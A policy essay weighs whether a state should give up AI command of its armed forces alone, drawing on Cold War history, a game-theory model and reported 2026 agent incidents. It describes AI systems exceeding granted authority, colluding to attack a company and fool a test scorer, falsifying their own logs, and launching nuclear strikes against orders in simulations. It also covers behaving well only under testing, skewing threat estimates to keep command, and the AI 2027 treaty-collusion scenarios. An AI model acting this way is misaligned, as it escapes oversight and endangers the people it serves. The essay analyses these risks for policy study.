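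Phillip Karber and Jerald Combs disputed Evangelista's reappraisal in 1998, arguing that American estimates were closer to the truth than he allowed and that even a reduced Soviet army was much stronger than the scattered Western units in Germany. The Soviet Union also rearmed from the late 1940s, and by Khrushchev's figures it had more than five million troops in the mid-1950s. The count of Soviet forces that was misleading for 1948 was therefore less misleading a few years later, but by then American rearmament had given Moscow a reason to build up its forces.

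The missile gap is a clearer case. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence analysts thought it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States had several dozen. It still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union built up its own force, passing the United States in land-based missiles by about 1970.

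Soviet secrecy and boasting caused much of this error. Khrushchev wanted the West to think him stronger than he was, so he claimed that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. Stalin had also hidden his country's weakness behind an uncompromising manner, which Jervis thinks was likely to make Western governments overestimate his strength. A weak state that fears attack has reason to bluff, and a successful bluff gives its rival reason to arm. However, a rival with fewer missiles than believed may still have hostile aims. In 1961 Khrushchev had few missiles but was trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin.

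### What this means for a postwar rollback

If Jervis is right, no American offer between 1945 and 1953 would have persuaded Stalin to join in a lasting rollback. The United States had already cut its forces by almost nine tenths without getting a settlement in return. It could still have reduced anything that did not affect the balance with Moscow, but on the main questions it would have had to wait for the Soviet leaders' beliefs to change, which took about forty years. The game described earlier had no outcome in which both sides gave up their advantage and felt safe, and better inspection would not have created one.

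Even then, narrower bargains were possible. Jervis thinks that mutual security in nuclear weapons became achievable once leaders on both sides were willing to give up hopes of superiority if the other side did the same. They could do this without liking each other's political system or agreeing about the future of Africa. But mutual security also required that neither side could gain by using its nuclear weapons, which became true only in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union had enough protected missiles of its own.

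If Jervis is wrong and Leffler is closer to the truth, much of the buildup was an expensive mistake that better information could have reduced. An exchange of reliable troop numbers in 1948, or of missile numbers in 1959, would have made each government think it more likely that the other would settle for safety. The United States was far stronger than its officials believed, so it could have taken more risks for an agreement and lost little if the offer failed. The institutions would probably have survived in either case, because the history after 1991 suggests that peace alone does not remove them.

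A government that has to decide soon after a war will not know which of these situations it is in. Historians have had Soviet records for more than thirty years and still disagree about Stalin. Two states that had handed command to AI systems would face the same uncertainty, and would probably find each other's strength even harder to judge. Analysts in 1961 could photograph a launch site and count the missiles, but no satellite can see the software that determines how well a rival's AI system would direct a campaign. A government afraid of looking weak would also have good reason to exaggerate its system's ability.

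## The case against giving up AI command alone

A government that cannot judge how good its rival's AI system is must still decide what to do about its own. The case for keeping AI command until the rival gives it up too rests on five premises:

1. AI command gives armed forces an advantage over human command that they can use in war.
2. The rival will keep its AI command.
3. The rival could exploit its advantage before the state that gave up AI command had made up for the loss.
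4. The rival might want to.
5. Keeping the AI system in command is less dangerous than that exposure.

If all five premises are true, a government should not revoke AI command unilaterally. The premise that keeping the system is safer than revoking its command depends mostly on how far the government can trust it, and the comparison would change if the system were misaligned. The other four premises concern the rival and the military balance, and a government could believe all of them without doubting its own AI.

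### How large the advantage is

The main reason to expect an advantage from AI command is speed, but an army can often get the same speed by assigning more officers. US Central Command claimed to have struck about one target every 86 seconds in Iran, and an advocate of AI command might say that the people approving the strikes limited the pace. If an officer needs ten minutes to check a target, though, seven officers working in parallel can keep up with that pace, as long as the strikes do not depend on one another.

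Extra officers help much less when each decision depends on the one before. A commander facing an offensive has to judge where the main attack is coming, then choose which reserve to send, then decide which roads to clear and which aircraft should cover the move. Six such decisions at ten minutes each take an hour. An enemy whose AI system made them all in a minute could change the situation before the human staff had finished. AI command might therefore have an advantage over decision support in a fast battle of maneuver or in missile defense. The Iran campaign is not evidence either way, because people were still approving the strikes.

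Much of the evidence about error comes from staff exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two that the US Army held in July 2025. Both used Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. On July 18, officers at the US Army War College played a game set in the Pacific. The organizers at first discouraged one team from using AI. Once allowed to use it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The officers noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, yet one still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

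In the exercise on July 1, student strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from the AI system Donovan. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems only extend patterns in their training data and lack the ability command requires to cope with truly new situations.

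That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and the students overlooked it too, so the exercise does not show that people do better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. Wilcox and Metcalf give no timings or error rates, and they call their evidence anecdotal. Both exercises also tested decision support rather than command. Under AI command, there might have been no officer to notice the resource problem after half an hour. But a system built for command would presumably have had the supply figures.

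The War College officer's deference is harder to dismiss, because it did not depend on how good the model was. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"* that people already tend to follow a computer's output, and more so when it sounds like a person who has thought the matter over. They offer no measurements of their own. If they are right, generals might, after a war, credit their AI system with victories that had other causes, and then overestimate what they would lose by revoking its command.

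A faster system can also be worse if it makes more mistakes. Suppose a human staff issues one major order a day and gets 5 percent of them badly wrong, while an AI system issues four a day and gets 20 percent wrong. Count each sound order as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of *c*. The human staff averages 0.95 − 0.05*c* a day and the AI system 3.2 − 0.8*c*, so the AI system is better only if *c* is less than 3. These figures are invented, but they show how the same system could be an advantage in directing supply convoys, where most mistakes do little harm, and a liability in a crisis where one wrong order might start a war with a nuclear power.

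After a war, a state would be comparing its AI system with the human staff it had left, which might be small and out of practice. A rival that kept its AI system would therefore have its greatest advantage just after the state gave up AI command, and the advantage would shrink as officers relearned the work. The government could reduce it in advance by training those officers while the AI system was still in command.

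### Whether the rival will keep its system

If one side gave up AI command alone, the rival would probably keep its own in the short run. Its generals can follow the same argument against acting alone and reach the same conclusion, and few governments would give up a military system within weeks because an opponent claimed to have done so. Over several years, the rival is less certain to keep AI command. One of its reasons for keeping it is fear of the other side's, and if the other side gave its up, some of that fear should fade.

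Governments also tend to overestimate what a rival has, as Americans did with the missile gap. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the United States may be making a similar mistake about China. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, carries three dangers: a rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

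They doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence before the United States. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or act in public as if it were in such a race. Washington has not consistently acted that way either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its advanced H200 chips under certain conditions. They trace much of the talk of a race to American technology companies that would benefit from it, and warn that this talk could push China into racing.

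Their doubts do not carry over easily to military command. A state can decline to race for superintelligence and still let an existing AI system direct its brigades, and outsiders would learn little from its public statements about what happened inside its headquarters. Their point that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise is more useful here. Two governments might examine the same pair of systems and disagree about which was better. A government could therefore keep AI command to match a rival's system that barely worked.

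The outcome also depends on whether the rival can see that a government has revoked AI command. If it can't, it has no reason to follow suit, but it also won't know about its new advantage until fighting starts. If it can, it might give up its own AI command, or it might attack while it has the advantage. A government that hopes its rival will follow therefore has to reveal its weakness when it is most vulnerable.

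### Nuclear forces and the time needed to recover

How long the state stays exposed depends on what it can fall back on. It might switch a stored AI system back on within hours if it had kept the system up to date and its units still knew how to work with it. Otherwise it would have to wait until its human staffs were good enough, which could take years. The rival's best opportunity would come while neither the system nor the staffs were ready.

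During that time, nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack would protect the homeland fairly well. In the early 1960s, the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, and its war plan included striking first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was about to begin. Yet the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that gets secret government records declassified, describes a White House briefing in September 1963 at which General Leon Johnson told President Kennedy, "There is no way, no matter what we do, to avoid unacceptable damage" in a nuclear war. By the following May, the Pentagon had 766 long-range missiles and 1,080 heavy and medium bombers for its war plan. If so large a lead could not keep the damage to an acceptable level, faster command probably could not either.

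AI might weaken this protection by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defenses nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues describe these fears but also report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. Others they cite think spies would soon wipe out any lead. Nobody can test these claims yet, but even a groundless fear of losing its deterrent could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

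Nuclear weapons offer much less protection to an ally or a disputed island. If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may think a limited attack is fairly safe. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. A rival with faster command could seize the island in two days, and the other state would have to accept the loss or threaten a nuclear war that nobody believes it would fight. The third premise is strongest in cases like this.

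A state with slower conventional forces might also rely more on nuclear threats. NATO relied on them in the 1950s, when it planned to use nuclear weapons early in any major battle in Central Europe. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state losing ground might even automate nuclear decisions. They mention the Soviet "dead hand," a system meant to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Taking conventional forces back from an AI system would not be worth it if it led a government to put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

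### How Eisenhower delegated nuclear authority and Johnson narrowed it

In the 1950s American leaders feared that a Soviet surprise attack would kill the president, cut his communications, or leave no time to ask him for a decision. President Eisenhower responded by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as predelegation. Like AI command, predelegation transferred authority for the sake of speed, though it transferred it to people. Eisenhower began with air defense. James Lay recorded for the National Security Council, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, that on April 18, 1956, Eisenhower approved the use of atomic weapons, under specified conditions, against aircraft attacking the United States.

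In May 1957 Eisenhower approved broader guidelines that also covered retaliation. Turning them into instructions took until the end of 1959, partly because he kept tightening the wording. Burr (2001) follows the drafting through the declassified records in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out," though he admitted that a fast reply might require more delegation. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In December Eisenhower worried that they might pass the authority down, for example to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, and wanted any such delegation to require his specific approval.

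The instructions described the attacks that could justify nuclear use, including a submarine firing missiles at the United States, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on American territory. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs required commanders to use procedures approved by the president to confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

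Even so, the instructions were dangerous because, for American forces overseas, they mostly made no distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Warsaw Pact troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Burr thinks Eisenhower accepted the risk because he did not believe Soviet leaders would choose to destroy their own country.

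Kennedy left the instructions in force, and in March 1964 President Johnson approved a version he understood to be basically the same. According to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, which McGeorge Bundy wrote that September, the rules depended on what the weapons would hit. To stop an air or space attack, or a submarine about to fire on the United States, commanders could act without contacting the president if reaching him would take too long. To retaliate for a nuclear attack on the country, or to answer a major assault on American forces abroad, they had to make every effort to reach him. After an assault abroad, they could strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union itself. Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons against military forces alone was "a very much less serious matter."

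The rules for an attack on the United States were much cruder. If the president was dead or out of reach, commanders could launch an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, China and all their allies, regardless of which one had attacked. The Joint Staff's director, General Andrew Goodpaster, clarified in March 1964 that this included every country in the bloc except Yugoslavia. By then the main American war plan let the president leave China out, but the emergency instructions did not give commanders that choice.

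According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford proposed changes to commanders' existing orders on October 14, 1968. Commanders would strike the Soviet Union or China instead of automatically striking both, and they could respond on a limited scale to a small or accidental attack. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, called the existing orders "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

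Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, thinks the decision reflected a new nuclear stalemate, in which a huge automatic reply made less sense because the Soviet Union could do terrible damage in return. It is unclear from the documents why the change took so long or what a "limited response" would have involved. Johnson left the 1956 air-defense authority in force. In 1998, unnamed sources said that some elements of predelegation still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

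Johnson narrowed the authority without any Soviet concession, less than two months after Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia. The growth of secure nuclear forces probably made this easier. A bomber base or an unprotected missile might be destroyed before leaders could make a decision, but missiles on hidden submarines could be held back. By May 1964 the United States had 208 missiles on submarines. A government that wanted to return command to humans might likewise start by making its forces less dependent on a fast reply.

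The comparison has limits. Commanders never used their nuclear authority, so narrowing it required new orders and briefings, while revoking AI command could mean rebuilding whole staffs. The generals also knew they were standing in for the president and expected to hand the decision back once they could reach him. Because the change was secret, Moscow could not exploit it or respond to it.

### Returning offensive operations first

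The 1968 decision suggests that a partial revocation of AI command should return offensive operations to humans first and missile defense last. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in under fifteen minutes, while a staff usually has days or weeks to plan an offensive. Human command is therefore less of a disadvantage in offensive operations than in missile defense. The rival also has most reason to fear offensive operations, and a wrong order there could do far more harm.

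A government would still have to define what counts as defense. Bundy called it "essentially defensive" to attack a submarine that was about to fire on the United States, but the submarine's crew would have seen an American attack in international waters. An AI system in charge of missile defense could similarly decide that the best way to stop missiles was to destroy their launchers. To prevent this, a government might let the system control only interceptors, and only over its own territory and waters. Some dangers would remain. Erskine and Miller warn that automated defenses could start a war, for example if encounters between unmanned submarines or aircraft escalated, or if a system responded automatically to a cyberattack. Defenses can also shoot down the wrong aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, which is a serious error but much less so than launching a mistaken offensive.

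The authority to use nuclear weapons was easy to divide because Eisenhower had written separate rules for separate cases. AI command might be harder to split. The same aircraft can intercept bombers in the morning and attack airfields in the afternoon, and if humans commanded only the attacks, they would have to compete with the AI system for aircraft and tankers. A government would probably have to assign particular units to each mission and accept that both would be less efficient.

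For a state with secure nuclear weapons, partial revocation would probably remove most of the added danger to its own territory, because human command would mainly slow operations in which a few extra hours seldom decide whether the country survives. It would do less to protect a distant ally. AI-directed interceptors and mines could help hold an island, but retaking it would require an offensive under human command against a faster opponent. A state committed to defending such an ally could station more defenses there before returning its offensive forces to human command, though its rival might take the buildup as preparation for an attack.

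### Whether the rival would use its advantage

No government can rule out that a rival will turn aggressive, so it is almost always true that a rival might want to exploit an advantage. That possibility matters less than how likely the rival is to act, and the early Cold War gives some reason to think the chance can be low. Eisenhower ruled out a preventive war against the Soviet Union while the United States held a large nuclear lead, although military planners kept the option of striking first on warning of an attack.

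Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and Americans feared a Soviet one. Yet the National Security Archive finds that a first strike was never part of Soviet military doctrine. Some Soviet officers wanted the ability to strike on warning, but senior political figures such as Alexei Kosygin rejected the idea. Each government was more cautious than the other assumed. This is only one rivalry, however, and nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from modest aims and how much from fear of retaliation.

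A rival could also use its advantage without fighting. As in Powell's example, a state that expects to do better in a war can demand more in peace. It might press harder over a border or fishing grounds, or insist that an ally of the weaker state close a foreign base. Such pressure is more likely than an invasion and easier to survive.

Revoking AI command would affect the rival's motives as well as its opportunities. Rendall and colleagues write that states have often gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that a nuclear power would attack another merely for developing AI, but note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A state that returned its offensive forces to slower human command would give its rival less reason to attack out of fear. If the rival wanted territory, however, the change would only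 make attacking easier. It would also have reason to attack soon, because its advantage would shrink as the other side's staffs recovered. Which effect matters more depends on the government's estimate of its rival, as in the game described earlier.

### Why the choice looks more dangerous than it may be

To show that revocation is dangerous, its opponents have to estimate how likely the steps leading to disaster are together and how bad the result would be. Showing that each step is possible only makes revocation look dangerous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI command gives a real advantage, a 90 percent chance that the rival will keep it, a 40 percent chance that the rival could exploit the advantage in time, and a 20 percent chance that it would choose to. If each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all four is about 5 percent.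 If partial revocation cut the 40 percent to 20, that chance would fall to about 2.5 percent.

The numbers are invented, and another government might reasonably estimate 30 percent. A 5 percent chance of losing an island is also very different from a 5 percent chance of losing the country. But if a general tells ministers only that the rival has the system, could attack and might want to, they could overestimate the risk even if every point is true.

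Political leaders have reason to give more weight to how dangerous giving up AI command looks. If a president revokes it and the rival then attacks, opponents will blame the president's order even if the AI system would have done no better. If the president keeps the system and nothing happens, nobody learns whether revoking it would have been safe. If the system later causes a disaster, the president can say that the generals recommended it and that the rival had one too.

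The opposition can also win votes by accusing a government of weakness, as Kennedy did in 1960 over the missile gap. The public can't easily check such a charge, because the officers and companies that run an AI command system know the most about it and have the most to lose if its authority is revoked. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem in the debate over AI regulation. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, warn of losing ground to competitors, and companies with privileged information and an interest in the outcome can exaggerate the foreign threat.

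But voters may also punish a leader for giving away control. In the 1964 election the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, talked publicly about predelegation, and Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told Johnson that this was inaccurate and could expose him to a "charge of deception," and advised him to admit that instructions existed for some special emergencies. Johnson never corrected the statement, presumably because he thought admitting the delegation would hurt him more. The public might likewise be more relieved than alarmed if a president announced that human officers were taking back command from a machine.

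Johnson had little to fear from voters when he narrowed the nuclear instructions in 1968, because the change was secret, the Joint Chiefs supported it, and he was not running for reelection. A government could not revoke AI command so quietly. It would have to retrain thousands of officers and reorganize their units, and both its voters and its rival would probably notice.

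## How a misaligned AI in command changes the choice

The case for keeping an AI in command assumes that it endangers its own side less than the rival would if the AI were removed. This is easiest to defend while the AI makes only ordinary mistakes, because officers can count them, compare them with a human staff's and correct them. A misaligned AI might perform very well and still use its authority for something its operators would never accept, such as continuing an offensive after a cease-fire.

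### Adding the system's own danger to the game

The payoffs in the earlier game assumed an AI system that did what its operators wanted. Let *m* be the harm a state can expect from its own system while that system is in command, meaning how bad the harm would be multiplied by how likely it is. Keeping AI command now brings T − *m* if the rival gives up its own and P − *m* if the rival does not. Giving it up still brings R or S. As long as the denominator below is positive, giving it up is the better choice when

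*p* > (P − S − *m*) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

This extension is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are invented, like the original ones. With R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the table shows how likely the rival must be to give up its AI command before a government should do the same.

| Expected harm from the state's own AI (*m*) | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 2/3 | Not even certainty is enough |
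| 1 | More than 1/3 | Not even certainty is enough |
| 1.5 | More than 1/6 | More than 1/2 |
| 2 | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

The last column is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which no amount of trust was enough. At *m* = 1.5, a state that alone keeps its AI gets 3.5, less than the 4 it would get if both sides gave theirs up. A state no longer gains by cheating, so the game has become a Stag Hunt. Once *m* rises above 2, a state should take command back from its AI even if it is sure its rival will not.

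Even if misalignment is unlikely, its expected harm can be large, because losing control of the armed forces might be far worse than anything on a scale from 0 to 5. If that loss were a harm of 200 on the scale, a 1 percent chance of it would make *m* equal to 2. The danger from the rival can also be far worse than the scale allows. If being the only one to give up AI command would be ruinous, with S at −20, *m* would have to reach 22 before a state should give it up regardless of what its rival did. A government that expects to be conquered could therefore reasonably run a large risk with its own AI, unlike one with secure nuclear weapons.

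The danger also depends on what the AI commands. Suppose *m* is 0.2 for missile defense and 1 for offensives, and that a government giving up AI command alone would lose 2 for missile defense but only 1 for offensives, before counting *m*. If R − T is 1 in both cases, the government should return missile defense to human command only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 60 percent. It should return offensives if it thinks there is any chance at all. Misalignment therefore strengthens the case for starting with offensive operations.

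The rival's AI may be misaligned too, but that does not affect the choice of whether to act alone. If the rival keeps its system, the state is exposed to that system whether or not it keeps its own, so the harm lowers P and S equally. The harm does, however, make mutual rollback more valuable. If each state's AI threatens its own side with a harm of 1 and the other side with a further harm of 1, the gain from moving from mutual AI command to mutual human command rises from 2 to 4. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a model, suggesting that each country might do well to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, because a fully autonomous enemy could be more dangerous than a human one.

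The cancellation is exact only if the rival's AI is equally dangerous whether the state keeps its own AI or gives it up. Two AI systems reacting to each other might escalate a border clash faster than one system facing human commanders, which would be another reason for the state to give up its AI. But the state's own AI might be the only thing fast enough to stop an attack that the rival's AI launched against orders.

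### What agents did in 2026

There is no public record of an AI system misusing command over armed forces, so any estimate of *m* has to rely on other evidence. Most of the recent evidence is about civilian AI agents working on computers.

Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported in October 2026 that AI agents had exceeded the authority their users gave them in 19.2 percent of thousands of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That figure depends on the tasks the researchers chose, and many oversteps may have been trivial, so it does not show that a military system would exceed one order in five.

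The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found fewer cases, but they were more serious. Scientific American reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. The tests covered seven models, but 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the case that most concerned the institute, an agent used sustained and possibly deceptive tactics on a real software maintainer, though nobody had specifically told it to. The maintainer rejected the agent's code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

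The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out. Abdullahi notes in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the institute could not tell whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people or thought they were in a fictional test. In a military headquarters, a system that mistook a war for an exercise could do as much damage as one that wanted to cause it.

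The largest incident began in a test of hacking skills at OpenAI in July. Agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined mainly because they expected it to help the group trick the program that scored the test. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks.

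The investigators also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions, in small ways, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. A military command system would probably run as many copies of one model, and its supervisors would rely on logs and on some copies to check others. These safeguards would do little if the copies cooperated and could edit the logs.

The incident does not show that the agents wanted power or meant to harm OpenAI. Whenever they explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on one week of activity.

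Simulated wars are closer to the military case, though the models tested are older. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not make the models safer. Nobody had trained these models to command forces, and a model may treat a simulated war as a story in which dramatic choices are expected. The studies are a reason to test a command system for disobedience, but they cannot show how often one would disobey in a real war.

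### Whether testing would expose the system

A defender of AI command could reply that *m* is small and that ordinary testing would reveal it if it were large. Armies put equipment through years of trials before relying on it. In the hypothetical case, the system has also been through a war, which is a harder test than any exercise, and has served its government throughout. Investigators caught the agents in the 2026 incidents, and most of those agents overstepped because they went too far in trying to finish their assigned tasks. If a command system's task is to defend the state, its excesses might at least favor the state.

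This argument works well for ordinary faults. Several years of fighting would show whether a system misjudged supplies or mistook friendly aircraft for enemy ones, and officers could estimate how often. But eagerness to finish a job can be dangerous in a commander, because a system that overstepped its authority to win could start a war its government was trying to avoid.

Tests also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will work. The agent that deleted a Meta researcher's email had handled a small test inbox properly for weeks, according to SmarterArticles. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction to wait for approval when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. A headquarters cannot rehearse a full-scale war, so its command system would face some conditions for the first time in combat.

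An AI system's wartime record cannot show how it will respond when the government revokes its authority. During the war, a government that wants to win and a system that aims to win, or to keep its authority, will mostly favor the same orders. Their aims diverge when peace comes, and the order to give up command may be the first that the system has any reason to resist.

An AI that can recognize a test is even harder to judge. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in ten chance that its AI is misaligned, and its tests never flag an aligned system. If the tests would catch half of all misaligned systems, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If most misaligned systems notice the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only one in ten, a clean result lowers it only to about 9 percent, and the government learns almost nothing.

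Fujimoto and Benz believe that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Research into models' internal workings has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Even after a failure, the cause can be hard to find. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehavior could take weeks or months. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected a side effect of training but was not certain. A defense ministry that had bought its system from a company would probably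 know less than the company did.

Governments would therefore be choosing without a reliable value for *m*. A low estimate is reasonable for a narrow system that controls only interceptors, because it can do little wrong without someone noticing. Clean test results are much weaker support for a low estimate when the system is very capable and plans whole campaigns.

### When the system supplies the threat estimates

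After years of AI command, a government might also depend on the AI for its view of the rival. The AI would sort satellite images and intercepted messages, estimate the enemy's strength and predict what would happen if humans took over. In the game, the government would then get its values for both the AI's *m* and the size of P − S from the AI itself.

Suppose the true values are the first set, with *m* at 1. A government should then give up AI command if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one third. If the system reports itself perfectly safe and exaggerates the rival's strength so that S appears to be −1, the threshold becomes 3/(1 + 3), or three quarters. A government that put the chance at 60 percent would keep AI command when it should have given it up, and each false estimate might look like ordinary caution.

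*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which such dependence could develop. Researchers at a fictional American company notice signs that its most advanced model is sabotaging safety research. The evidence is circumstantial, because the warning signals also go off when nothing is wrong. A committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model, largely because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The model then designs a successor that is loyal to it and becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals. The successor persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and commanders put aside their discomfort at removing humans from decisions. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

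An AI system could, without lying, learn to report every ambiguous movement as a threat if its developers trained it on the approval of officers who worried about being surprised. Officers already tend to defer to machines that seem confident, and they might take these reports as a sign that the system was thorough.

The best protection is probably a small intelligence staff that uses its own sources and reaches its conclusions before seeing the AI system's. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap because they did not depend on the people who had been predicting one. Such a staff would be slower than the AI and would miss things, but its errors would be unlikely to favor keeping the AI in command unless its officers owed their careers to the system.

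### Why a government might hide the problem

Even a government that discovered a serious fault in its AI might keep quiet and try to patch it. If it announced the fault, its rival would learn that the government's forces might fail in a war and would probably soon enter the weak period that follows revocation. Fujimoto and Benz cite a common criticism of arms control along these lines, that openness can reveal weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

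If the two systems are alike, a government that hides a fault in its own could miss a chance for both sides to give up AI command. Both may have trained their AI with similar methods, so a fault in one is some evidence of a fault in the other. Suppose each government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will give up AI command. If both believe that their own system is safe, both keep it, because each would need that chance to be at least two thirds before giving it up. If both learn that *m* is 1, the threshold falls to one third and both give it up, without trusting each other any more than before.

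A warning that its AI is misaligned can change a rival's choice only if the rival believes it. In a second ending to *AI 2027*, the Americans shut down their misaligned model and build a safer one. Their diplomats then warn the Chinese that China's system is probably misaligned too, and offer to prove it if given access. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and refuse. The Americans propose tests that the Chinese could run themselves, and the Chinese have older models build and run them. The system passes, but the Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has long run security at the data centers.

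The Chinese leaders in the story had some doubts of their own months earlier, when they learned what had happened with the American model. But they feared that acting on those doubts unilaterally would put them further behind, so they chose a quick remedy that seemed promising.

A government's warning that its rival's AI is misaligned is weak evidence, since the government would have reason to give it whether or not it was true. An admission that its own AI is misaligned is more believable because it gives the rival an advantage, but for the same reason few governments would make one.

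### A treaty shaped by the AIs

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a treaty between the United States and China, and in both the AIs shape its terms.

In the first scenario, the two countries have built huge arsenals by 2029 under the guidance of misaligned AIs. The AIs propose that a single new AI, designed to want both nations to prosper, replace them both. International monitors watch the United States replace its old AI on all its chips. But the two old AIs did not want to fight each other, so they have designed the new one to serve a compromise between their own aims. It has no rival, and neither government can resist it.

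In the second ending, only the Chinese system is misaligned. It secretly tells the American system that it will betray China in return for a share of the resources of space. The two systems write a decoy treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. A jointly designed AI running on special chips enforces both the treaty and the private bargain. The American system reports the whole arrangement to the White House, while the Chinese system tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's response to mass protests, and the government falls.

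In both versions, the treaty passes inspection. Monitors can confirm that each country has installed what the treaty requires, but the AIs chose those requirements. The game models mutual rollback with two players, but here there are four, because the two AIs are also negotiating over their own future.

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they present it as one of many possible futures and say they are guessing how systems smarter than any human would behave. The scenario requires AIs that can find a secret channel to each other and enforce a bargain that at least one government knows nothing about. A system trained for years to defeat the enemy's AI might also be unlikely to cooperate with it. Nothing that agents did in 2026 comes close to such a bargain, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack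 secretly cooperated with others that were supposed to have no connection to them.

Misaligned AI systems could also obstruct demilitarization in a milder way, without conspiring. Governments would probably use their AI systems to draft proposals, predict the other side's response and judge which functions humans could safely take back. A system with a bias toward keeping its role could affect all of that through many small pieces of advice. Human institutions also protect their roles, but they do it openly. In 1947 the Navy helped design the weak office that was supposed to supervise it, and officials in Washington knew that it was defending its own interests. Officials who received a draft from an AI system might not think to ask whether it was biased in the same way.

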